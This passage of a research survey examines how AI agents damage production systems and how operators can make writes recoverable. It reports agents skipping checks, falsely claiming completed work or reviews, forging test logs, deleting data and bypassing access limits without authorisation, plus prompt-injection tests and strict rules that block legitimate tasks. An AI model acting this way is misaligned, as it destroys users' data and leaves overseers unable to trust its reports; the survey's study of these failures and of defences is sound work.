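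The remaining explanation, probably the one engineers give most often, is that agents get credit for finishing, while nobody sees the risks they avoid. Suppose a developer trains an agent by rewarding it when its result passes a test. An agent that compares 1,000 checksums and finds no errors earns the same reward as one that skips the comparison, or less if the comparison uses up its time before the job is done. Over many tasks, training could favour agents that skip checks. This is plausible, but the studies here tested finished models and didn't examine how their developers had rewarded them.

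The wording of a task can similarly reward completion. Kaya and colleagues told agents that the disk was 95% full and that they should reduce usage "now, whatever is taking the most room". Protected records were permanently lost in 114 of 324 trials with unrestricted accounts. A backup copy of the orders lost records in 72 trials, and the audit log lost records in 53. Permanent loss was much rarer, at 12 of 323 trials, when the task was to get a failing report working again, which an agent could do by deleting the orders that broke it. The first prompt called for immediate action, gave size as the only criterion, and arguably permitted deleting anything large, so some of those agents may have been following instructions.

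### Can an agent stop instead?

If agents lean towards finishing, telling them that they may stop should help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twelve models on 144 simulated scenarios, which included tools for bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each user made a harmless request that left out something important, and the simulator was set up to make trouble more likely. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note.

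Each model worked under three sets of instructions:

- The standard instructions didn't mention quitting.
- The optional version added that the agent could quit at any time.
- The explicit version told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences, or if it needed more information to act safely.

A researcher who didn't know the benchmark wrote the explicit version, so its wording is less likely to have been tailored to the test. A language model, Qwen3-32B, scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

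Offering the option alone raised safety by 0.17 points on average. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that a simple offer doesn't overcome. The offer's small effect fits that conclusion, but it could also mean that the models didn't detect the danger until they had instructions on what to look for.

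The averages hide large differences between models. The table compares the standard instructions with the explicit ones.

| Model | Quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

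On average, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and the six open models gained about 0.15, mostly because the open models rarely quit. GPT-5 started far safer than the others and gained less, which suggests that a stronger model can avoid some of these mistakes without quitting the task.

Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks but remained almost as helpful as before, probably because its helpfulness score had only been about 1 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. GPT-4o's helpfulness dropped noticeably, by 0.31 points.

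The benchmark consists only of risky scenarios, so it can't measure how often an agent would abandon safe work. This matters because the explicit instructions are very strict. An agent can almost never rule out bad consequences when it writes to a production system, so one that obeyed literally would refuse the attachment job even if the engineer had given it a perfect procedure. An operator would do better to name specific conditions for stopping, such as a checksum that doesn't match, a missing backup or a refused permission.

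Without such instructions, agents seldom stop in time. In SABER, Claude Opus 4.6 made a justified safety refusal in 7.7% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 4%. In 9% of the Opus runs that ended in harm, the agent recognised the risk only afterwards. Refusing was often the wrong answer in that benchmark, because many tasks had a safe method that the agent only needed to choose.

The quitting study didn't measure the harm done by stopping halfway. An agent that quits after moving 612 attachments has avoided a shortcut, but it leaves the company with a partly finished move, just as a crash would. Quitting does the least harm before the first write. After that, the harm depends on whether the work has clean places to stop. The slow procedure provides one at the end of each batch of 100, when every copied file has a matching checksum and a correct pointer, and all the originals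 are still in the table.

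## False reports of success and what incident counts show

A false report of success makes other failures worse, because people rarely look for damage without a reason. For example, if an agent quits after moving 612 of 1,000 attachments but reports that it moved and checked them all, the engineer closes the ticket and nobody looks at the other 388. Had the agent reported where it stopped, the engineer could have had the rest moved the same afternoon.

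### What the delay costs

Mistakes tend to be easier to repair early. A company can refund a duplicate charge on the same day with a short apology, but a month later the customer may have found it on a bank statement and disputed it. Some ways of recovering data also expire. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, and Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours. A user who believes an agent's report of success may not check until after both periods have ended.

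A false report can also make the 30-day wait in the attachment job useless. If 12 copies are incomplete but the agent reported that it had compared every checksum, someone will trust the report and delete the originals, including the only complete versions of those 12 files.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The setup should have cost about $30.

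An agent can also pass on another agent's false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can relay claims from its subagents (agents it has given part of the work) without verifying them.

### Three ways a report can be wrong

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as a final report in which the agent claims that it completed the task as required, but the record of its actions does not support that claim. If an agent fails and says so, its report is faithful.

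This definition relies on the agent's own record, which can itself be misleading. After a late commit, the record may show a timeout, an empty list of posts and one successful retry, while customers see two posts. It therefore helps to distinguish three cases:

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent couldn't know | Claude Opus 5.5 listed the LinkedIn posts again after its retry and reported success. The late first post then appeared. |
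| The agent didn't check | GPT-5.4 Mini got a server error when it sent an email. It sent the email again without looking in the Sent folder and reported success. The first email had gone out. |
| The claim contradicts the agent's own record | A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 only to add new code. It changed a configuration file, then claimed to have reverted the change when it hadn't. |

The first two examples come from Li's recordings of LIMBO episodes, and the third from a user's complaint that Al Hasan and Biswas collected. A more careful model could have avoided the second and third errors. It couldn't have foreseen the late LinkedIn post, but it could have reported that the first attempt had timed out and might still go through.

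### What agents reported in LIMBO

Each LIMBO agent ended its task by filing a report with a status ("completed", "partial" or "failed"), a short summary and a list of any operations whose outcome was uncertain. Li could then compare the report with the independent ledger of what had happened.

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes had at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these episodes. In 80% of the 1,279, it also listed no uncertain operation, so someone reading the report would have had no reason to look for a duplicate.

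The 90% may include agents that had no reason to doubt their claims. Li's duplicate rates imply that roughly 85% of the duplicates came from late commits and redelivery, which an immediate check can't reveal. But after a late commit, the agent had seen a timeout and should have mentioned it in the list of uncertain operations.

### Claims that contradict the transcript

Smyth and colleagues isolated the third case by asking agents to review a set of files, then checking the transcripts for which files they had opened. They tested twelve models in 1,140 runs, on tasks such as a security audit and a review of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to process at once. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's input.

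Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The table shows what they reported to the user in those runs.

| Model | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

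Grok made few false claims, mostly because it did not say how much it had read. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers chose demanding sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The agents were also reading files rather than changing a live system. But comparing 1,000 checksums is similarly tedious, and an agent could also stop early there and claim to have finished.

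*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined tasks that do change data, comparing the agent's closing message with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. An agent might write that it had processed a refund when the database contained none. Such false successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's check may not explain the whole gap.

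Asking a second model to read the conversation helped little. Advani tested five models as judges, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83.

Some false reports start with a tool that doesn't make its failure clear. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) gave agents tools that failed, and in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, the agents asserted a value they didn't have or invented a reason for withholding it. When the tool returned an explicit failure message, they reported the failure honestly. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the false answers to roughly a tenth.

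Training may also encourage false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models in the file-review study still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped with impossible tasks without changing what a model reports when it fails to finish a feasible task.

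### Replit: a false report that recovery was impossible

A false report can also be too pessimistic, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore his database.

It's unclear whether the agent had tried a rollback or only assumed that it wouldn't work. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data or started rebuilding it by hand. This case, like the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recoveries, suggests that a user should ask the hosting company before accepting an agent's statement that the data is gone.

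### Why a confession is weak evidence

After an incident, users often ask the agent why it acted as it did, and some publish the answer as a confession. As in the PocketOS case, the model generates a plausible explanation from the session history, which includes the commands the agent sent but not a full account of what inside the model led to them.

The wording of the question can also steer the answer. Asking "Why did you ignore my instructions?" assumes that the agent ignored them, and an apology that cites a human motive, such as panic, fits the conversation whether or not anything like panic affected what the agent did. If the harness has shortened the history since the incident, the model also lacks some of the information it had when it made the decision.

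Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models' explanations left out what had led to their answers. Those studies didn't test confessions after an accident, so this evidence is indirect.

Al Hasan and Biswas quote an agent that wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." Investigators can use the Git history to check whether the agent broke the code, but no log can show whether it was trying to blame anyone. A confession can therefore suggest which actions to check without establishing the agent's motive.

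Rerunning the agent in the same situation would provide better evidence. Suppose investigators restore the PocketOS test environment and run the agent 100 times with the credential error and 100 times without it. If the agent deletes the volume in 30 of the runs with the error and in none of the others, the error contributed to the deletion. This test requires the complete session history and a safe copy of the system.

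### 547 failures from GitHub

To find out what goes wrong in ordinary use, Al Hasan and Biswas collected complaints from GitHub, where users report software problems as public "issues". They started with 16,586 issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two other annotators then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had caused no operational harm, which left 547.

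To classify the failures, the first author drafted a list of categories from published research and 118 of the issues. The other two annotators practised on 100 issues together, then coded test sets of 30 and 39 issues on their own. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The three then coded the remaining issues independently, discussed disagreements until all three agreed, and added a category whenever they found a new kind of failure. The final list has 33 types of risk.

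| Label | What the agent did | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 221 |
| Destructive operation | Permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation | 134 |
| Authorization bypass | Got around an access limit | 100 |
| Deception | Claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having done it | 86 |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a fake test log | 53 |
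| False assurance | Confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 |

The annotators also rated severity from 1 to 5. They rated 176 failures as high (severe, but recoverable with a lot of manual work) and 150 as critical (immediate and irreversible). Together, these 326 make up almost 60% of the total.

One issue can have several labels. For example, an issue about an agent that deletes files against instructions and then claims to have restored them could count in three rows. The six rows above therefore add up to 644 for only 547 issues. Al Hasan and Biswas add the last three rows to get 189 "incidents", but because of the overlap, these could be anywhere from 86 to 189 separate issues.

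They also state that words such as "deception" describe the agent's output, not its intent. An agent that never ran the tests and one that lost the test results from its history could both write "all tests pass", and both reports would be labeled deception. The paper departs from this distinction when it says that agents manipulate their environment "to feign task completion", which describes an intent that the labels can't establish.

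An issue counted as "confirmed" if the annotators judged that it described a real safety failure, but they relied on what users had written and often didn't have the original prompt.

### Why the counts give no failure rate

Al Hasan and Biswas's data can't give a failure rate because they have no count of runs. Their 547 failures are only those that users reported in public and the filters kept. That would be about 1 failure in 1,800 runs if users had run the agents a million times, and about 1 in 180,000 if they had run them 100 million times. The true rate would be higher in both cases, by an unknown amount, because many failures go unreported. Dividing 547 by the 16,586 issues doesn't give a failure rate either, since most issues aren't about safety and users rarely open one after a successful run.

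Users are also more likely to report a deleted database than a small nuisance. Some invented numbers show how much this can distort the severity figures:

| | Severe failures | Mild failures |
|---|---|---|
| Number that happen | 100 | 9,900 |
| Share that users report | 60% | 0.4% |
| Reports | 60 | about 40 |

Here 60% of the reports describe a severe failure, although only 1% of the failures are severe. A similar bias could produce the 60% in the GitHub study, but nobody knows how strong that bias is. False reports of success also distort the counts, because users can't complain about damage they haven't noticed.

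The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the reported failures, but that may be because developers use agents for these tasks most often. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't compare risk per task. Yet they write elsewhere that letting agents change a codebase "significantly increases the likelihood of a systemic safety breakdown", which may well be true but can't be concluded from these counts.

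The failures also come from coding tools with public issue trackers, and many concern a few popular tools such as Claude Code. Companies often handle incidents internally, so an agent that double-charges customers through a private billing system would probably never appear in the data.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118, of which 22.58% involved an inaccurate report by the agent about its own work. Because the total number of sessions is known, this gives a rate of about 18 false reports per 100 sessions, counting only those that a developer noticed and complained about in the chat.

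In this collection, 90.5% of the problems made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but didn't cause irreversible damage. The results differ from those of the GitHub study partly because Tang and colleagues counted any objection, while Al Hasan and Biswas looked only for safety failures. The severity labels are also rough, since a model assigned them and they matched human experts' labels in only 64% of cases.

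### What would give a rate

To measure how often agents damage production systems, researchers would need three kinds of data:

1. Independent ledgers of effects. The payment service, database or object store has to record what happened, because the agent's report may be wrong. Comparing the ledger with what users asked for would reveal duplicates and missing writes that nobody has complained about.
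2. Complete action logs, including those from successful runs. They would show what the agent knew when it made its report, and so whether it couldn't know the outcome, didn't check or contradicted its own record.
3. Disclosed numbers of runs and near misses. The runs supply the missing total, ideally broken down by task and by whether the agent could write to production. A near miss is a harmful command that something stopped in time, such as a deletion that the database refused.

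Suppose a company reports 200,000 billing runs, and the payment service's ledger shows an unintended second charge in 40 of them, or 1 in 5,000. If the logs show that late commits or redelivery caused 30 of the 40, the company should add idempotency keys before it looks for a better model. If idempotency keys had already blocked another 300 repeated charges, those near misses would show how much the company depends on the keys.

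Part of this data already exists. Of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, 5,785 came from developers who agreed to share their logs. Those logs contain the agents' actions and the developers' replies, but no independent record of what happened in the outside services.

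## Making writes recoverable and limiting their reach

Until companies publish such data, an operator can't know which failure is most likely to come next. But some protections work whatever the cause, either by making a write recoverable or by limiting what the agent can reach. A backup, for example, can restore a table whether the agent crashed, guessed the wrong database or took a shortcut. All these protections take extra time or storage, or leave some tasks unfinished.

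### A charge, an account and an email

Suppose an agent signs up a new customer. It charges the customer $200, creates an account and sends a welcome email. A different service handles each step, so no database transaction can cover all three.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $200 | Refund $200 | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a fee |
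| Create the account | Close the account | Usually a record that the account existed |
| Send the email | None | An email that the customer may already have read |

The harness can hold the email back until the other steps have succeeded, but it has to run the charge immediately because the agent must know whether the payment went through before it creates the account. The same is true of any step whose actual result the agent needs before it can continue.

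For those steps, the harness records how to offset each one. After the charge succeeds, it records "refund charge 8841", and after the account is created, it adds "close account 5520". If a later step fails, the harness carries out these actions in reverse order, closing the account and then refunding the charge. Refunding first would leave an open account that nobody had paid for. Software engineers call such a chain of steps and compensating actions a saga.

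The agent has to send the email last. If it sent the email before creating the account and the account service then failed, the customer would get a refund and an email welcoming them to an account that doesn't exist.

### What compensation depends on

*GoEX* (2024) proposed running a model's actions first and having users check them afterwards, with an undo feature and limits on the possible damage. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied the saga pattern to multi-agent plans, pairing each operation with a compensating one.

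*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on model prompts to find the right compensating action and fill in its inputs, since a model can get either wrong. For example, it might refund the wrong charge. It's safer if a developer writes the refund into the payment tool in advance and the harness stores the charge's number.

A compensating action is also a write, so it can fail like any other. If a refund times out, for example, the harness needs an idempotency key to retry it safely. The agent may also lack permission to perform the compensating action. *Agent libOS* treats every compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation.

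When no later write can adequately offset an action, someone has to decide beforehand whether to allow it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether they can be offset fully, partly or not at all. An agent would then need explicit permission for anything irreversible.

### Three ways to build a transaction over several tools

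Few agent systems can undo their changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, finds any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines held-back steps with compensation. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole task on a private copy of the files and keeps outgoing messages in a queue. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) divides data analysis into small units and discards any unit that fails a check.

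| | Atomix | Cordon | Agentic Transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transaction covers | Steps that have to succeed together, such as a booking | The whole task | One round of exploring, running code and checking |
| Reversible steps | Run at once, with compensation after a failure | Run on a private copy | Run in a workspace that keeps only approved results |
| Irreversible steps | Wait until the commit | Wait until the commit | None in the test |
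| Main tests | Simulated customer service, websites, email | Risky office and coding tasks | Questions about data files |

### Atomix: holding back the email

In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The reservations run immediately, and Atomix records how to cancel each one. It intercepts the email and reports to the agent that it is queued.

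When the agent has finished, the harness seals the transaction so that no more steps can be added. Atomix then waits for earlier work on the same bookings to end and checks that nothing the agent read has changed since. If the check passes, it sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, for example because a step had failed or a check had rejected the plan.

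| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and repeat the work | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 legitimate emails in a parallel test. Two other methods matched Atomix's zero, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of extra code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

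Atomix depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. A label from the tool's developer may not be enough. Waghmare and Sufi note that the Model Context Protocol specification warns against trusting a tool's hints, including the one that marks a tool as destructive, unless they come from a trusted source.

Atomix's advantage in recovering from failures is less clear. In a test of GPT-4.1 on 30 customer-service tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of going wrong. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of the tasks without leftover or duplicate changes. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work reached 53%, which is not a statistically significant difference, while the other six alternatives reached 0–7%. On website tasks with the same failure rate, another alternative came close, with 48% to Atomix's 57%.

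Atomix helped much less when failures were clustered. When 10% of calls failed independently, the agent completed 73% of the customer-service tasks with Atomix and 27% without protection. When failures came in bursts of three, at a similar overall rate, it completed 67% with Atomix and 60% without. Real outages tend to come in clusters, so the tests with independent failures probably make Atomix look more useful than it would be in practice.

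Atomix also cannot release two irreversible steps at the same instant. If it has to send an email and make a bank transfer, the email may already have gone out when the transfer fails. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that preventing this would require the outside services to support a joint commit.

### Cordon: checking the whole task at the end

With Cordon, the agent edits a private copy of its files. Later steps read that copy, so the agent can build on its own changes while nobody else sees them. At the end, Cordon checks all the pending changes and messages together before applying or sending any of them.

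Checking the list of pending changes can reveal problems that a check on single commands would miss. In one test, the agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder it was allowed to change. The list of pending changes then contained more deletions than the policy permitted, so Cordon discarded them.

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always did something forbidden, such as deleting many files or leaking a secret. Cordon stopped the forbidden action before it took effect in all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon looks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch unforeseen mistakes.

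Cordon increased the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 22.7%, when the operator's policy was to approve every risky action. When the policy was to reject them, tasks took 7.5% less time than without Cordon because the agent stopped sooner. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Discarding a failed step took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could then resume its work in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands never passed this test because they left untracked files behind. Adding Git's clean command raised the number of passes to 12 out of 15, and the other three trials failed because Git didn't restore changed file permissions.

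Cordon can roll back only local files and supported settings, so it could not restore rows that an agent deleted from a live PostgreSQL table through an outside tool. It either blocks tools it can't monitor or records that their effects are outside its control. If Cordon crashes partway through a command, a person has to find out how much of the command ran.

### Agentic Transaction: throwing away failed attempts

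Sun and colleagues' agent explores the data with read-only code, runs its analysis and checks the result. If the check fails, the agent discards the files and notes from that attempt and retries up to twice.

The researchers tested it on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With an open Qwen model, it scored 74.6 out of 100, compared with 64.0 for the same model in Claude Code. GLM-5.2 did much better than Qwen in Claude Code, and its gain was smaller, from 74.2 to 77.4. With both models, the agent ran more than twice as many code steps as it did in Claude Code.

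On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when the files and notes from failed attempts were left in place. A failed attempt can therefore mislead the agent later, even if it harms nobody else. None of the tasks changed a live service, so the study provides no evidence that the method would protect customers' data.

### Working on a database branch

An agent changing 1,000 rows usually needs to see the results as it goes. A database branch gives the agent a private version of the whole database. The agent works there, someone checks the result, and the database merges the changes into the live version.

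*Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a small database for web browsers in which an agent can change data on a separate branch and then merge it, using the commands `CREATE BRANCH` and `MERGE BRANCH`. Without branches, an agent has to restore entire snapshots after a failure, reconcile a scratch copy by hand, or keep its own undo log, which the paper calls "a database inside the database".

Copying a large database for every job would be slow and expensive. Databases avoid this with copy-on-write. Suppose the company's database takes up 500 gigabytes, divided into 8-kilobyte pages. A new branch starts as references to the existing pages, so it needs almost no space. When the agent changes a row, the database copies that row's page, changes the copy and points the branch to it. The live database keeps using the old page. Updating 1,000 pointers would copy at most about 1,000 pages, or 8 megabytes,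 plus some index pages.

Heavy use of branches is still slow. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several databases on work in which agents repeatedly create a branch, change it and evaluate the result. Systems that created branches quickly read data up to 5–4,000 times more slowly as the branches got deeper. Systems that read and wrote quickly took 25–1,500 times longer to create or switch branches. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that no system completed the benchmark even at a modest size. The attachment job needs only one branch, so it should be affected much less.

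### Merging with changes made in the meantime

Customers keep using the live database while the agent works on its branch. If each of the 1,000 records changes about once a month, there is a 75% chance that at least one changes in the live database within an hour of the branch's creation. Over a week, about 230 changes accumulate.

To merge the two versions, the database compares each with the state at the moment the branch began.

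| Record | On the branch | In the live database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | The pointer leads to S3 | No change | Use the branch's version |
| 413 | No change | The customer has a new phone number | Keep the live version |
| 414 | The pointer leads to S3 | The customer has uploaded a new contract | Conflict |
| 415 | The pointer leads to S3 | Someone has deleted the record | Conflict |

If the database kept the agent's version of record 414, the customer would see the old contract. Instead, the agent should copy the new contract to S3 and then set the pointer again.

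A merge can also succeed but leave the job incomplete. If a customer adds an attachment after the branch begins, the agent never sees it. The merge finishes without a conflict, and the new file stays in the table the agent was supposed to empty.

The branch doesn't extend to other systems either. If a script on the branch deletes a file from S3, it deletes the real file, and any email it sends reaches a real customer.

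### Delayed deletion and old versions

Some protections keep old data for a while after a change goes live. Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, works if someone notices the mistake in time. The company pays for the storage in the meantime, and the delay can be a problem if it needs the space or is legally required to erase the data quickly.

Amazon S3 can also keep old versions of files, a feature called versioning. Once the operator turns it on, uploading a file under an existing name preserves the previous version, and an ordinary delete request only adds a marker that hides the file. If a restarted script replaced 611 good copies with empty files, the company could recover the good copies, provided versioning was on before the accident. The company pays to store every version.

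A delete request that names a particular version still removes that version permanently. Amazon has a separate permission for such requests, so an operator can withhold it from the agent. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the storage settings, because it could then turn versioning off or schedule the old versions for deletion.

### Backups under separate credentials

A backup is useful only if it survives whatever destroyed the original. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the command that deleted the database also removed the backups or snapshots the customer could see. An operator can prevent this by keeping backups in a separate account, with credentials the agent never receives. The live system then needs permission to add backups but not to delete or overwrite old ones.

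More frequent backups reduce the work lost in a restore, but they cost more. Someone also has to test the backups, or a failed one may go unnoticed until the company needs it, as happened at GitLab.

*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reports that an agent apparently wiped the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show. Nobody could recover the edit, which the programme director blamed on a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the entire season again.

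The agent's role is unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware relies on the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the agent had access to the production server, which in television may just mean the server used to make the show. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the season, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave an agent too much access, but TV4 may also mean that no agent was involved. There is better evidence for the backup failure, because it comes from the programme director. Because of that failure, the team would have lost its edit no matter who or what deleted the files.

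### Narrow credentials

An operator can also restrict what the agent can destroy. For the attachment job, one credential could let the agent read the attachments, upload files to one folder in S3 and update the pointer field. PostgreSQL can limit a user's updates to a single column, so the agent couldn't change anything else in the customer's record. After the 30-day wait, the operator could issue a second credential that allows the deletions and expires after an hour.

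If the agent tried to delete the wrong table during the first part of the job, it would get a permission error. Restricting permissions this way takes time to set up, and it interrupts the job whenever the agent needs a permission that nobody thought to include.

Narrow credentials don't stop an agent from misusing the commands they permit. The agent could still set all 1,000 pointers to the wrong addresses, and a credential for uploading to S3 normally also lets it overwrite existing files. This is why restricted accounts made almost no difference on PostgreSQL in the experiment by Kaya and colleagues.

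*kRAIG* (Siva, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds pipelines for moving data between systems. For high-risk operations, the agent can use only approved tools, with read-only or limited write access. A language model also inspects each pipeline for commands such as `DROP TABLE` or bulk deletions, and the system rejects or rewrites any pipeline that contains them. The researchers tested how well the agent builds pipelines, but not how much damage these safeguards prevent.

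### Asking a person to approve

People approve most of the requests they see, and Grigorev approved the command that deleted the course platform. They are more likely to spot a mistake when the request is more informative. An engineer learns almost nothing from "Run cleanup.sh?" but can see both the target and the problem in "Delete 1,000 attachments from the live database; 12 have no complete copy in S3". The harness should compile this summary from the pending commands and the systems themselves, because the agent's summary may be false.

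Asking an engineer to approve every write isn't practical. At ten seconds each, 3,000 approvals would take more than eight hours, and the engineer would probably stop reading long before the end. Approving all the deletions as one list might take a few minutes.

The approval must then apply only to that list, or the agent could add to it afterwards. In Cordon, an approval covers one action, one destination and a limited period. The data can still change while the request awaits approval, so the deletion should also be a conditional write.

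### The price of checking actions beforehand

Automatic checks are faster than people, but strict rules can block useful work. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured this with LogAct's Voters, which approve or reject each action before it runs. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the data an agent reads contains malicious instructions. The agent ran on a model from 2024.

| Check | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
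|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 seconds |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 seconds |

The fixed rules rejected so many legitimate actions that the agent failed about half of its harmless tasks. The researchers then added a language model that could overrule a rejection after reading the user's request and the agent's log. The agent could then complete most of the tasks it had been failing, and no more attacks got through than before. But an action could go ahead if either the rules or the model allowed it, so the model could not stop a bad action that the rules had allowed.

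This test used injected instructions, and accidents may look quite different. The researchers also derived the rules from the tested model's own runs, which tailored them to these attacks. The low attack rate is therefore weak evidence that similar rules would catch an accident, such as an ordinary deletion run on the wrong database.

The loss of useful work is more likely to carry over to other settings, because a rule that forbids deletions also blocks legitimate ones. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in another test of injected instructions. Agents completed 82.7% of harmless tasks without protection, 42.7% under a strict policy, and 85.1% when the system held doubtful actions for a later decision.

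A check can also be out of date by the time the command runs. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore suggest that a Voter check whether the command uses a conditional write, rather than rely on the system's current state.

### Which remedy covers which failure

In this table, "yes" means the remedy can prevent or repair the failure where it applies, and "partly" means it helps only in some cases. The last three rows list narrower remedies that an operator can combine with the others.

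| Remedy | Operation stops halfway | Repeated action | Agents overwrite each other | Wrong system | Unsafe shortcut | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding steps back | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Steps whose answer the agent needs at once; tools that bypass the harness |
| Compensation | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Sent emails; deleted data with no other copy |
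| Branch and merge | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Files, emails and charges outside the database |
| Delayed deletion, old versions and backups | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Emails and charges; downtime; work since the last backup |
| Narrow credentials | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Harmful use of permitted commands |
| Human approval | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Mistakes that the reviewer overlooks |
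| Automatic checks beforehand | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mistakes that look like legitimate work |
| Idempotency keys | No | Yes | No | No | No | Services that don't accept keys; expired keys |
| Logs for crash recovery | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Steps whose outcome only the outside service knows |
| Conditional writes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Conditions that nobody wrote down |
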